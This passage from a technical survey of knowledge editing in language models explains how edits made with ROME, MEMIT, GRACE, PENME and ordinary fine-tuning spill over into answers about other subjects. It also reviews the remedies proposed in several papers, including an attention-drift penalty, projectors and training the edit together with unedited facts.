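To find where the error enters, the researchers ran the unedited model on such prompts and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of the edited model. The whole edit lowered the true answer's probability by 5.3 percentage points. Replacing the feed-forward outputs of six consecutive layers lowered it by up to 4.6 points, with the largest effects near the edited layer, as expected. Replacing attention outputs in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.7 points. The two effects overlap because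 changing a feed-forward output in an early layer also changes what attention retrieves later.

Each layer's attention has several heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much the head retrieves from each. Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of the prompt, some heads gave the edited subject far more weight after the edit than before. They call this *attention drift*.

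The more the attention weights had drifted, the more probable the edited answer was, with a correlation of 0.49. Counting only the weight on the last token of the edited subject's name, in the head that had changed most in each layer, raised the correlation to 0.55. The distance that the edit had moved the subject's vector had a correlation of only 0.01 with the edited answer's probability. How strongly later tokens attend to the subject therefore seems to matter more than how far the edit has moved its vector.

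A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation and doesn't establish a cause. The patching test is better evidence of one. Wang and colleagues recorded the unedited model's attention weights on each prompt and put them into the edited model, ten consecutive layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers raised the true answer's probability by 28.6 per cent and lowered the edited answer's by 54.0 per cent, in relative terms. Restoring only the attention weight between the last token of the prompt and the last token of the edited subject had almost as much effect.

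Applied to the averages above, those changes would raise the true answer from 10.5 to 13.5 per cent, close to the 13.8 per cent in the unedited model. The edited answer would fall from 24.9 to about 11.5 per cent. That is probably still well above its level before the edit, since Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured 4.6 per cent in a similar test. Drift therefore explains a large part of the effect, but not all of it.

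### Why this doesn't require key overlap

A simplified calculation shows what remains when the drift is gone. Take one attention head at the end of the prompt. Let $\alpha_t$ be its weight on token $t$ before the edit, $\alpha'_t$ its weight afterwards, $h_t$ the vector at that token before the edit, and $M$ the matrix that the head applies to what it retrieves. Suppose the edit changes the vector at the end of the edited subject's name by $\delta$. By the definition of key overlap, it changes the vector at the end of the neighbour's name by $p\,\delta$. If no other vectors change, the head's output changes by

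$$(\alpha'_e + p\,\alpha'_n)\,M\delta \;+\; \sum_t (\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)\,M h_t,$$

where $e$ stands for the edited subject and $n$ for the neighbour. The sum on the right is the effect of drift on what the head would have retrieved anyway. The term on the left is the part of the edit that reaches the head.

If the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject, $\alpha'_e$ is zero and the edit can affect the answer only through the overlap $p$. With an overlap of 0.02 and a weight of 0.6 on the neighbour, the head receives 0.012 of $M\delta$. If the prompt also mentions the edited subject and the head gives it a weight of 0.1, the head receives 0.112, over nine times as much, even without drift. If drift raises the weight on the edited subject to 0.4 and lowers the neighbour's to 0.3, the head receives 0.406. Patching would bring this back to 0.112 but not to zero, which fits the partial recovery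 in the experiment.

The head would receive nearly as much of the edit even if the overlap were zero. This is why Obama's birthplace can change although his own vector has hardly moved. For the same reason, choosing neighbours with dissimilar names, or of a different kind, gives no protection once the prompt mentions the edited subject.

AlphaEdit's projection probably can't prevent this either, since it limits the edit's effect on other keys, but the edit must affect the edited subject's key to work. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used AlphaEdit to make single edits to three models of seven or eight billion parameters, which then scored 93 to 99 per cent on plain neighbour prompts. It also tested the edited models on two-step questions. They got 30 to 58 per cent right when the question named the edited subject, and 2 to 12 per cent when it only implied the subject. The edit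 evidently depends on the subject's name being in the prompt, so good results on plain prompts don't show what happens when the name is included.

The type of question probably still matters. "Rome" is a possible answer to a question about where someone was born, and heads that retrieve places would retrieve it from the Louvre's vector. Wang and colleagues also put edited sentences before a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, where the edited answer was not a natural reply. After ROME edits, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, but fell from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent for GPT-NeoX.

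### Why editing makes the subject attract attention

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) objects that research on attention drift explains why edits go wrong but not why they succeed. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the reasons are linked. ROME searches for any vector that makes the model give the new answer. A vector can do this by containing the right information, or by making later tokens attend to it so strongly that they ignore everything else.

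For 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, the researchers searched for the vector without accounting for its effect on attention weights. In about half of these edits, the new answer still reached a probability of 95 per cent. For these facts, the neighbourhood score with the edited sentence placed before the prompt was 40.3 per cent, compared with 16.0 for ordinary ROME and 56.0 for the unedited model. Success on reworded prompts fell from 100 to 91 per cent.

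The other facts were harder to insert this way. Their neighbourhood score rose from 9.0 to 37.7 per cent, but success on the edit prompts fell from 98.4 to 71.4 per cent. Under ordinary ROME, facts that were harder to insert also had more attention drift, with a correlation of 0.75. The edits most likely to bleed through attention therefore seem to be those that replace the most firmly established answers.

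### A penalty on drift during the edit

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, lets the search use attention but penalises excessive use of it. At each step, it looks for heads whose weight on the subject's last token exceeds the largest weight that any head in the same layer gave that token before the edit. For those heads only, it adds a penalty to the quantity that the search minimises:

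$$\gamma \sum_{l}\sum_{h\in H_l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(A_{l,h}\,\|\,A'_{l,h}\big).$$

$H_l$ is the set of offending heads in layer $l$. $A_{l,h}$ and $A'_{l,h}$ are the attention weights of head $h$ at the end of the edit prompt before and after the change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search averages this over several random texts placed before the prompt. Penalising every head worked less well, both for the edits and for other facts, presumably because a successful edit needs some change in attention.

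The table gives percentages without and with the penalty. The neighbourhood scores are for prompts with the edited sentence in front.

| Model | Editor | Neighbourhood score, unedited | Neighbourhood score, edited | Success on reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 62.0 | 30.4 → 49.4 | 99.6 → 96.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 62.0 | 38.0 → 47.4 | 95.5 → 93.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.3 | 52.2 → 58.5 | 99.5 → 96.9 |
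| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 64.3 | 30.6 → 45.6 | 99.5 → 98.9 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME | 58.3 | 8.8 → 35.0 | 98.8 → 96.1 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | MEMIT | 58.3 | 16.2 → 18.5 | 90.5 → 89.2 |

The penalty recovered about 60 per cent of what ROME had lost on GPT-J but very little of what MEMIT had lost on GPT-NeoX. Success on the edit prompts fell from 99.9 to 97.4 per cent for MEMIT on GPT-NeoX and stayed above 99 per cent in every other case.

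These success rates understate how much the penalty weakens edits, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. On reworded prompts, the penalty lowered the new answer's average probability after ROME edits from 76.9 to 53.7 per cent in GPT-J and from 64.1 to 47.0 per cent in Llama 3. Some of the protection might therefore come from weaker edits. But when Wang and colleagues weakened ROME in other ways, such as by shortening the search, edits of the same strength damaged other facts more than edits made with the penalty. The penalty also lengthens each ROME edit to GPT-J from 7.8 to 9.7 seconds.

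Nothing in the table suggests that newer or larger models are safe. ROME did far less harm in Llama 3 than in GPT-J, but MEMIT did more. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also found that MEMIT did more harm than ROME in Llama 2 7B, where the score fell from 58.4 per cent before editing to 46.7 after ROME and 25.4 after MEMIT. GPT-NeoX, the largest model tested, had the lowest scores. These results are for one edit at a time. In a model with thousands of edits, a long text is much more likely to mention at least one edited subject.

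Zhang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Learn the Inference. An unedited model can often use a new fact correctly if the fact is in its prompt. They therefore train the edit so that the model's internal vectors and predictions resemble those of the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this raised the neighbourhood score after the edited sentence from 32.6 to 49.7 per cent and lowered success on reworded prompts from 99.3 to 96.3 per cent. The gain and the loss are almost the same as with the attention penalty, although this method doesn't constrain attention weights directly. It is limited by how well the unedited model uses facts in its prompt, and that model scored 64.8 per cent on the same test.

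## Editors that look edits up, and fire on similar prompts

The attention penalty and Learn the Inference both write the edit into the model's weights, where it can affect the answer to any later prompt. A lookup editor leaves the weights unchanged, stores each edit separately and applies it only when a prompt is similar enough to the edit. An edit about the Louvre then has no effect on a question about Big Ben unless the lookup wrongly matches the question to the edit.

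### How GRACE decides whether an edit applies

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) introduced a lookup editor that later papers often use as a baseline. GRACE attaches a list of edits to one layer of the model, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model read the edit prompt, so it can reflect the whole question, whereas ROME's key usually reflects only the name. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE uses 100 steps of gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer.

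For a new prompt with activation $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$ and compares its distance with that entry's radius $\epsilon_i$:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h - k_i\rVert < \epsilon_i,\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the stored value and $f$ is the unedited layer. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

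This makes bleeding all or nothing. A ROME edit gives another subject a fraction $p$ of its change, whereas GRACE gives the whole value to a prompt just inside the radius and nothing to one just outside it. Small disturbances therefore can't add up over thousands of edits. A large lead for the true answer often protects a neighbour from a ROME edit, but it protects much less once GRACE has replaced the layer's output. Even then, the model may not give exactly the edited answer, because later layers can read the other subject's name from earlier tokens.

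GRACE changes the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit lies close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the existing radius by its starting value instead of adding an entry. If the answers differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Widening let GRACE store 1,000 edits to a small T5 model in 137 entries. It could also increase bleeding in relations with few possible answers, since each nearby edit that inserts "Asia" can make the same entry cover more prompts.

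### When another subject is closer than a paraphrase

*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the lookup can go wrong. An edit made with the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" should also apply to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is". In the model's internal representations, however, a prompt with similar wording, such as the Portsmouth one, is often closer to the edit prompt than a true paraphrase is.

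To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave each of 500 CounterFact edits a paraphrase and a similarly worded prompt about another subject. In the second layer, the prompt about the other subject was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was for 10 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL, 11 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 46 per cent in T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters. The T5-small figure is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

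In most models, the share was higher in the first layer than in the next few, rose again in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the end. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that attention gradually mixes information from different tokens. They chose the second layer for their editor because look-alikes caused fewer problems in early layers, so the figures of 10 and 11 per cent are probably close to the best case for those models.

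They call the problem *lexical bias*, but the test doesn't fully separate shared words from shared meaning, because the Portsmouth prompt is also the same kind of question about the same kind of thing. Across CounterFact, neighbour prompts share no more words with the edit than paraphrases do, with an average overlap of 0.29 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Word order may matter more, since neighbours share slightly more two-word sequences with the edit than paraphrases do.

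The researchers also averaged the vectors over all of a prompt's tokens, unless the model had a special token for the whole sentence. An editor that uses only the last token's vector could give different results. In the example, the edit and the Portsmouth prompt both end in "is", while the paraphrase ends in "of", so comparing last-token vectors from an early layer would probably favour the Portsmouth prompt over the paraphrase even more.

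### Choosing a radius

Suppose the Portsmouth prompt is at a distance of 2 from the Pittsburgh edit and the paraphrase is at a distance of 3. With a radius of 1, the edit applies to neither, so it fails when a user rewords the question. With a radius of 4, it applies to both, and the model gives Pittsburgh's new twin city as Portsmouth's. A radius of 2.5 is the worst choice, because the edit applies to Portsmouth but not to the paraphrase. If the two distances were swapped, a radius of 2.5 would apply the edit to the paraphrase and leave Portsmouth unchanged.

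For an edit with several paraphrases $p_j$ and look-alikes $n_j$, a radius works only if

$$\max_j d(k,p_j) < \epsilon \le \min_j d(k,n_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the edit's key $k$. The test used one paraphrase and one look-alike per edit, but a CounterFact record has two paraphrases and ten neighbours. The share of edits for which no radius works is therefore probably higher than the test suggests. GRACE also starts every entry with the same radius, which can be wrong for a particular edit even when a suitable one exists.

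Hartvigsen and colleagues tried starting radii of 0.1 and 3.0 on T5. The larger radius improved results on unseen rewordings, while the smaller one best preserved the model's answers to unrelated questions. GRACE's rule for conflicting edits also has a drawback. With 300 CounterFact edits, Rizwan and colleagues counted 1,554 entries in the list. The rule had shrunk the radii of 268 of them, and 301 keys had been lost.

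### Why GRACE looks almost perfect on UniEdit

When Chen and colleagues tested GRACE on UniEdit, it left between 99.97 and 99.99 per cent of other answers intact, the best result of any editor they tried. GRACE's edits rarely applied to anything but the edit prompt, so this result doesn't contradict the warning about look-alikes. On questions that should have reflected the edit, GPT-2 XL scored 28.04 per cent before editing and 28.00 after, GPT-J 33.04 and 33.16, and Llama 3.1 8B 51.81 and 51.89.

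Because the match is so narrow, few similar prompts trigger an edit. The high locality score therefore doesn't show that GRACE can distinguish between subjects. Rizwan and colleagues' results show what would go wrong if someone widened the radius to make edits more useful.

The pattern also appears outside UniEdit. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE on zsRE with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. After up to 1,000 edits, success on reworded questions was between 1 and 6 per cent, while locality was 100 per cent. Hartvigsen and colleagues had found much better generalisation, but they gave GRACE some wordings of each question as edits and tested it on the others, so it could have several keys near each test question.

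The HoReN researchers blame part of GRACE's failure on its use of ordinary distance, which depends on the length of an activation as well as its direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, comparing only directions raised success on rewordings from 7 to 33 per cent. Their editor, HoReN, then moves the new prompt's vector $q$ slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles:

$$q' \propto 0.9\,q + 0.1\,\hat k.$$

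Here $\hat k$ is a weighted average of the stored keys, rescaled to length 1. This raised success to 93 per cent, while locality stayed at 99 per cent or above.

If one key dominates the average, the step raises a cosine similarity of 0.76 to about 0.80, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold slightly. The step can't by itself distinguish a paraphrase from a look-alike, and zsRE's random unrelated questions contain few look-alikes. On WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions share subjects and relations with the edits, HoReN's locality was only 63 to 68 per cent. Some of that damage may be to answers about the edited subjects themselves, and the researchers also attribute it to the dataset's more complicated prompts.

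### A projector that pushes look-alikes away

Rizwan and colleagues' remedy, PENME (Projector Editor Networks for Model Editing), changes the distances before the lookup uses them. It passes the activation through a *projector*, a small trained network with two layers. If $d$ is the distance between the projected edit and another projected prompt, the training loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 d^2 & \text{for a paraphrase},\\ \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{for a look-alike or another edit.}\end{cases}$$

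The first line pulls paraphrases towards the edit. The second pushes other prompts away until they are at least a margin $m$ from it. Each edit then gets its own radius, equal to the distance to its furthest training paraphrase plus a small allowance for unseen ones.

On 500 test edits, the share of look-alikes closer to the edit than the paraphrase fell with the projector from 46 to 6.4 per cent in T5-small, from 10 to 2.8 in GPT-2 XL and from 11 to 0 in Llama 2. Choosing a radius was still difficult because the distances for paraphrases and neighbours overlapped. In Llama 2, unseen paraphrases were on average 0.25 from the edit and unseen neighbours 1.38, but the furthest paraphrase was 1.59 away and the nearest neighbour 0.62. A radius of 0.6 would exclude all these neighbours but miss some paraphrases, while one of 1.6 would include every paraphrase and most likely the majority of neighbours.

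The table shows results after 2,000 CounterFact edits, as percentages. For PENME, a paraphrase counts as recognised if it triggers the right edit, and a neighbour counts as intact if it triggers none. MELO uses the same kind of lookup as GRACE but stores small weight changes. SERAC uses a trained classifier to decide whether an edit applies and a second model to answer.

| Editor | Paraphrases recognised, GPT-2 XL | Neighbours intact, GPT-2 XL | Paraphrases recognised, Llama 2 7B | Neighbours intact, Llama 2 7B |
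|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.3 | 99.6 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| MELO | 2.0 | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SERAC | 40.8 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.2 | 78.8 | conflicting figures | conflicting figures |
| Fine-tuning | 39.5 | 85.1 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| PENME | 87.5 | 84.7 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
| PENME, projector trained on other edits | 76.8 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 87.1 |

(For MEMIT on Llama 2, the paper's text contradicts its table.)

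PENME is the only editor here that fires on most paraphrases but not on most neighbour prompts. In GPT-2 XL, however, it fires on about 15 per cent of neighbour prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent for GRACE. The version tested stores the new answer as text and returns it directly, so each time it fires wrongly, the stored text replaces the model's answer.

On T5-small, the lookups in MELO and GRACE could hardly tell paraphrases from similar-looking neighbours. MELO recognised 3.7 per cent of paraphrases but fired on 20 per cent of neighbours. GRACE recognised 14 per cent of paraphrases and fired on 14 per cent of neighbours, although the paper's text implies 8 per cent for neighbours.

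The comparison favours PENME because its projector learned from paraphrases and look-alikes for the same edits, including half of each edit's neighbour prompts, while GRACE needs only the edit itself. The last row of the table is a fairer test, since the researchers trained that projector on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then froze it. It recognised fewer paraphrases but protected neighbours just as well. On zsRE, however, this version preserved Llama 2's answers to only 71.6 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with 98.7 per cent for a projector trained on the edits in question. The projector's training on CounterFact's look-alikes evidently doesn't carry over fully to differently worded questions.

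Llama 2's projector placed every test paraphrase closer to its edit than the look-alike was, yet 13 per cent of neighbours still triggered an edit. One reason is that a neighbour can trigger any of the 2,000 stored edits. Llama 2's misfiring prompts had an average word overlap of about 0.27 with the edit they triggered, compared with 0.20 with the edit they were meant to test. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to overly large radii for some edits, rather than to shared words. But prompts that correctly triggered nothing had an overlap of only 0.10 with their nearest edit, so shared words probably still contribute.

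### Fifty people called John

Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, tested subjects with partly matching names. Their editor, CHECK, uses a separate model called Contriever to turn stored edits and new questions into vectors. They combined 50 people called John, or a variant of that name, with 10 relations to make 500 pairs. They wrote each pair both as a string of subject and relation and as a sentence with the answer missing, then compared each vector with itself and with all the others.

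Many different pairs scored as high as identical ones with the dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths, but their scores didn't overlap with cosine similarity, apart from rounding. More look-alikes had a similarity of around 0.9 with full sentences than with bare strings, perhaps because the sentences shared more words. CHECK therefore uses bare strings and cosine similarity.

The clean separation offers limited reassurance. A vector's cosine similarity with itself is always 1, so a look-alike could match that score only if its vector had the same direction. The test included no paraphrases, although a user's question will rarely match the stored text exactly. It also mixed different kinds of similarity. Of the 124,750 possible comparisons between different pairs, only 12,250 involve two Johns and the same relation. Some of the high scores may instead come from comparing two similar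 relations for the same John.

A second experiment better indicates how genuine matches score. On 100 cases of multi-step questions, CHECK was most accurate with a similarity threshold between 0.75 and 0.85. Its accuracy fell steeply from 0.90 upwards, presumably because it began to miss questions to which an edit applied. But with the chosen threshold of 0.8, look-alikes that score around 0.9 would count as matches.

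As another safeguard, CHECK first identifies the person in the question and, if that person has stored edits, searches only those. Otherwise, it searches all the edits. The safeguard therefore helps least when a question is about a John whose facts nobody has edited, which is when an edit to another John could spread to him.

### Other kinds of lookup

An editor can also make a mistaken match less harmful. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, present SoftEdit, which stores a small change to the model's final layer instead of a fixed output. When a prompt is close enough to a stored key, SoftEdit temporarily applies the change, so the answer can still depend on the prompt. Its training also penalises changes that erase differences between similar questions. But SoftEdit is designed for questions with several plausible answers, not for facts about named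 subjects.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matches, so it doesn't need a radius. Some recent models have a built-in memory that looks up a vector for each short sequence of tokens. EngramEdit stores changes to these vectors for sequences of two, three or four tokens that end at the last token of the subject's name. Each change applies wherever the same sequence appears, so two people whose names end in the same two tokens share part of an edit. To limit this, it penalises changes to short or common sequences more heavily.

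The researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters. The edits worked on 97.0 per cent of reworded prompts, and the score on neighbours fell from 86.8 per cent before editing to 85.2 per cent. Using only two-token sequences gave 96.4 per cent on reworded prompts and 84.5 on neighbours, while using only four-token sequences gave 57.8 and 87.4. A broader match again reached more paraphrases but slightly lowered the score on neighbours. However, CounterFact's neighbours rarely have names that end like the edited subject's, so the test would miss most of the unintended changes to other subjects that this kind of lookup is likely to cause.

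## Facts learned by ordinary fine-tuning

Nearly all the editors described so far are purpose-built, but models usually learn facts by gradient descent on ordinary text. Facts learned this way also change answers about other subjects. After training on one text that linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion, a model began to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

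### One surprising text at a time

The vermilion example comes from Sun, Aksitov and colleagues' *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate most of the 1,320 short texts in a dataset called Outlandish. Each text ends in one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword has 110 texts, in eleven styles that range from plain facts to false encyclopedia entries and randomly shuffled words.

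The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text. While a model trained on Wikipedia or on ordinary instructions in batches of eight, they replaced one of the eight examples with the text for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated a *priming score* for the keyword $w$:

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_x \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w\mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(w\mid x)}.$$

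The average is over the test prompts $x$, and a score of 1 means no change. A score can be high even when the model still answers correctly. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the score is 100, but a user would hardly ever see the word. Here, though, the keyword often displaced answers to which the model had given fairly high probability, and also appeared more often in sampled text.

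The spread was mostly limited to prompts about the same kind of thing. A newly learned colour became much more likely in prompts about other colours, but only slightly more likely in prompts about countries or jobs.

### Improbable words spread further

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements available before training. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword when it read the rest of the text. Priming was common when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little above that. The pattern held in two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. The denominators in the scores can't have produced the pattern, because they are the same for texts with the same keyword, which share test prompts.

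The relationship appeared after the model had trained on a text just three times, once every 20 batches. It was much weaker when the text was put in the prompt instead. The researchers also trained a model on 100 CounterFact statements in the same way. The priming scores for these statements covered a narrower range than those for Outlandish, so tests based on CounterFact may miss the worst cases.

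Key overlap may explain why improbable words might spread further. To raise a word's probability to 90 per cent, training must add about 4.4 logits if the word starts at one in 10, but 13.7 if it starts at one in 100,000. If the trained word is "vermilion" and a prompt about sand receives 30 per cent of that change, the odds of "vermilion" after that prompt rise about fourfold in the first case and sixtyfold in the second.

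Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation. In PaLM 2, priming increased along with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma the two were not linked in this way. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism. The overlap argument also predicts a gradual increase, not a threshold near one in 1,000.

### Two ways to reduce the spread

The first remedy is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, one text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first describes them as bright red-orange, then adds that "vermilion" is the more accurate word. Sun and colleagues tried this on the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

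The researchers chose the worst cases, so some scores might have fallen on a second measurement anyway. But two other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less, which suggests that making the keyword less surprising did help. The remaining effect can still be large. If a score of 100 falls by 75 per cent, the word is still 25 times as probable as before training.

The second remedy leaves the text alone and, after training, cancels the largest 8 per cent of the changes to the model's weights. This lowered the median priming score by 96 per cent in PaLM 2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama, while memorisation of the text remained largely intact. Cancelling only 4 per cent had a mild effect. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and can't explain why it works. When they kept only the largest 15 per cent of changes, both memorisation and priming survived. The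 largest changes therefore seem to cause most of the priming, although the model can learn the text without them.

### Why there is no single key

ROME writes to one matrix, using one key from the end of a name. Gradient descent changes every matrix that it trains, and every token it reads can contribute a key. Let $k_t$ be the vector that enters a matrix $W$ at token $t$ of the training text, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training error with respect to the matrix's output there. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\sum_t g_t k_t^T$. If another prompt has the vector $k'_s$ at its token $s$, the matrix's output for that token changes by

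$$-\eta \sum_t (k_t^T k'_s)\, g_t.$$

Each term in the sum is a vector multiplied by an overlap, as in ROME, but there is one term for every token in the text, and the same happens in every layer. Shared words such as "color" and "is" can therefore carry the change from joy to sand, as they probably did between neighbours in the 2022 fine-tuning tests, and separating the keys of the two subjects wouldn't confine it. The sum also lacks ROME's whitening, so directions that nearly all keys share count in full. (The formula is for plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser that Sun and colleagues used, also rescales the change to each weight.)

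*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general formula, from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, for how training on one example $x$ changes the prediction for another, $x'$. The effect depends on the error on $x$, the model's current prediction for $x'$, and a kernel

$$\mathcal K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^T,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. The kernel does for the whole network what key overlap does for one layer. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it stayed fairly stable during training in an example with handwritten digits. If that also holds for language models, it should be possible to estimate before training which answers are at risk.

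### Invented towns with familiar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the effect of names directly. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B which countries thousands of invented places were in, then asked it about real places it had known before. Some invented names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate sets replaced one or two tokens of a realistic name with random ones.

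The table shows the results after training on 10,000 places of each type. The similarity is the average cosine, before training, between the last-layer vectors for the invented names and those for real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
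| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the loss rose to 39 points for realistic names but stayed between 0 and 4 for random identifiers. Both cases used the same relation and training method, so a shared relation did little damage unless the invented names also resembled those of real places.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory that, like ROME's, links each subject's key to an answer. A new fact changes another subject's logits in proportion to the overlap $\rho$ between the two keys. Over $M$ new facts, the chance that the model forgets an old one increases as

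$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j^2,$$

becomes smaller, where $m$ is the true answer's lead and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. As with many small edits in sequence, the disturbance grows with the square root of the number of facts.

The raw cosines in the table can't be the overlaps in this formula. A million random identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 would make $S$ at least 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names could make it at most 10,000, yet the realistic names did more damage. Whitened overlaps might fit better. Kaplan and colleagues treat the theory as a guide to which facts are at greater risk, not as a way to calculate the loss.

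*Self-distillation* reduces the loss of known facts by penalising differences between the model's predictions and those of a frozen earlier copy. In an experiment with real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak, while fine-tuning with self-distillation lowered it by about 2. The model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts, compared with 95 per cent without the penalty. Penalising changes in the weights instead protected known facts much less.

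### Training on the edit together with unedited facts

An earlier remedy adds facts that should stay the same to the training data. If the model already answers one of these correctly with high confidence, that fact's gradient is close to zero and has almost no effect at first. Once the edit starts to make the correct answer less likely, the gradient grows and counteracts the change. This correction acts through the fact's own keys, so it should protect other facts best when they have similar keys and need the same kind of answer.

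Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary fine-tuning to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. They trained the model to predict only the answer, not the whole sentence. For each edit, they added 15 versions of the prompt with random text in front and 20 random facts from a separate part of CounterFact.

| Training data | Reworded prompts, all layers | Neighbourhood score, all layers | Reworded prompts, layers 3–5 | Neighbourhood score, layers 3–5 |
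|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 17.7 | 83.5 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Edits only | 62.1 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| Edits and varied prompts | 92.5 | 38.0 | 98.6 | 54.2 |
| Edits, varied prompts and unedited facts | 93.6 | 72.0 | 96.8 | 80.2 |

The unedited facts raised the neighbourhood score by 34 points when all layers were trained and by 26 when only layers 3 to 5 were. Success on reworded prompts did not fall by more than two points in either case. Training only those three layers gave a higher neighbourhood score than MEMIT's 73.7 per cent for the same number of edits. The all-layer version trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the weights themselves, but this made almost no difference to the neighbourhood score in GPT-2 XL.

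Many of the randomly drawn facts added to training would have shared a relation with the edits, often in the same wording. CounterFact has only a few dozen relations, so 200,000 draws would cover each common one many times. Some of the added facts may also have been false. One of the paper's two examples puts Haines Borough, which is in Alaska, in Nevada. A false statement could still help the model learn that the answer depends on the subject, but it would be a poor way to preserve what the model knows.

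Gangadhar and Stratos found that similar facts worked better than random ones for single edits to GPT-2 XL, but they don't report the scores for random facts. Random facts may have worked less well because a set of 15 might include none with the edit's relation. With the 15 most similar facts, the neighbourhood score was 69.0 per cent, compared with 40.4 for plain fine-tuning in 2022 and 75.4 for ROME.

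The method made GPT-J's output much more repetitive. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data largely corrected this but slightly lowered the overall editing score. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, partly attribute fine-tuning's poor reputation to earlier tests that trained on each edit until the model had learned it before moving to the next. Repeated passes over all the edits in small batches worked much better.

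### Which unedited facts hold others in place

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, varied the known facts in the training mix. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, subject of study and university, and taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of these known people and tested it on the other 1,000. In four other versions of the fine-tuning data, they replaced the known people with unfamiliar ones in the questions about one attribute.

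On average, accuracy on that attribute fell from 54 to 25 per cent for the people in the test. It fell by only 1.5 points for the other three attributes, where the training questions still concerned known people. For example, training the model on new universities made it less accurate about the universities of people it had already learned about, but had little effect on its accuracy about their birth years. The same pattern appeared with real facts about capitals, occupations, headquarters and languages.

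They also replaced between 5 and 100 per cent of the known people for one attribute with unfamiliar ones. When the remaining known people stayed in the training data, accuracy fell slowly until unfamiliar people formed the majority. When the researchers removed those known people, even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy. Known facts with the same relation as the new ones therefore seem to matter most.

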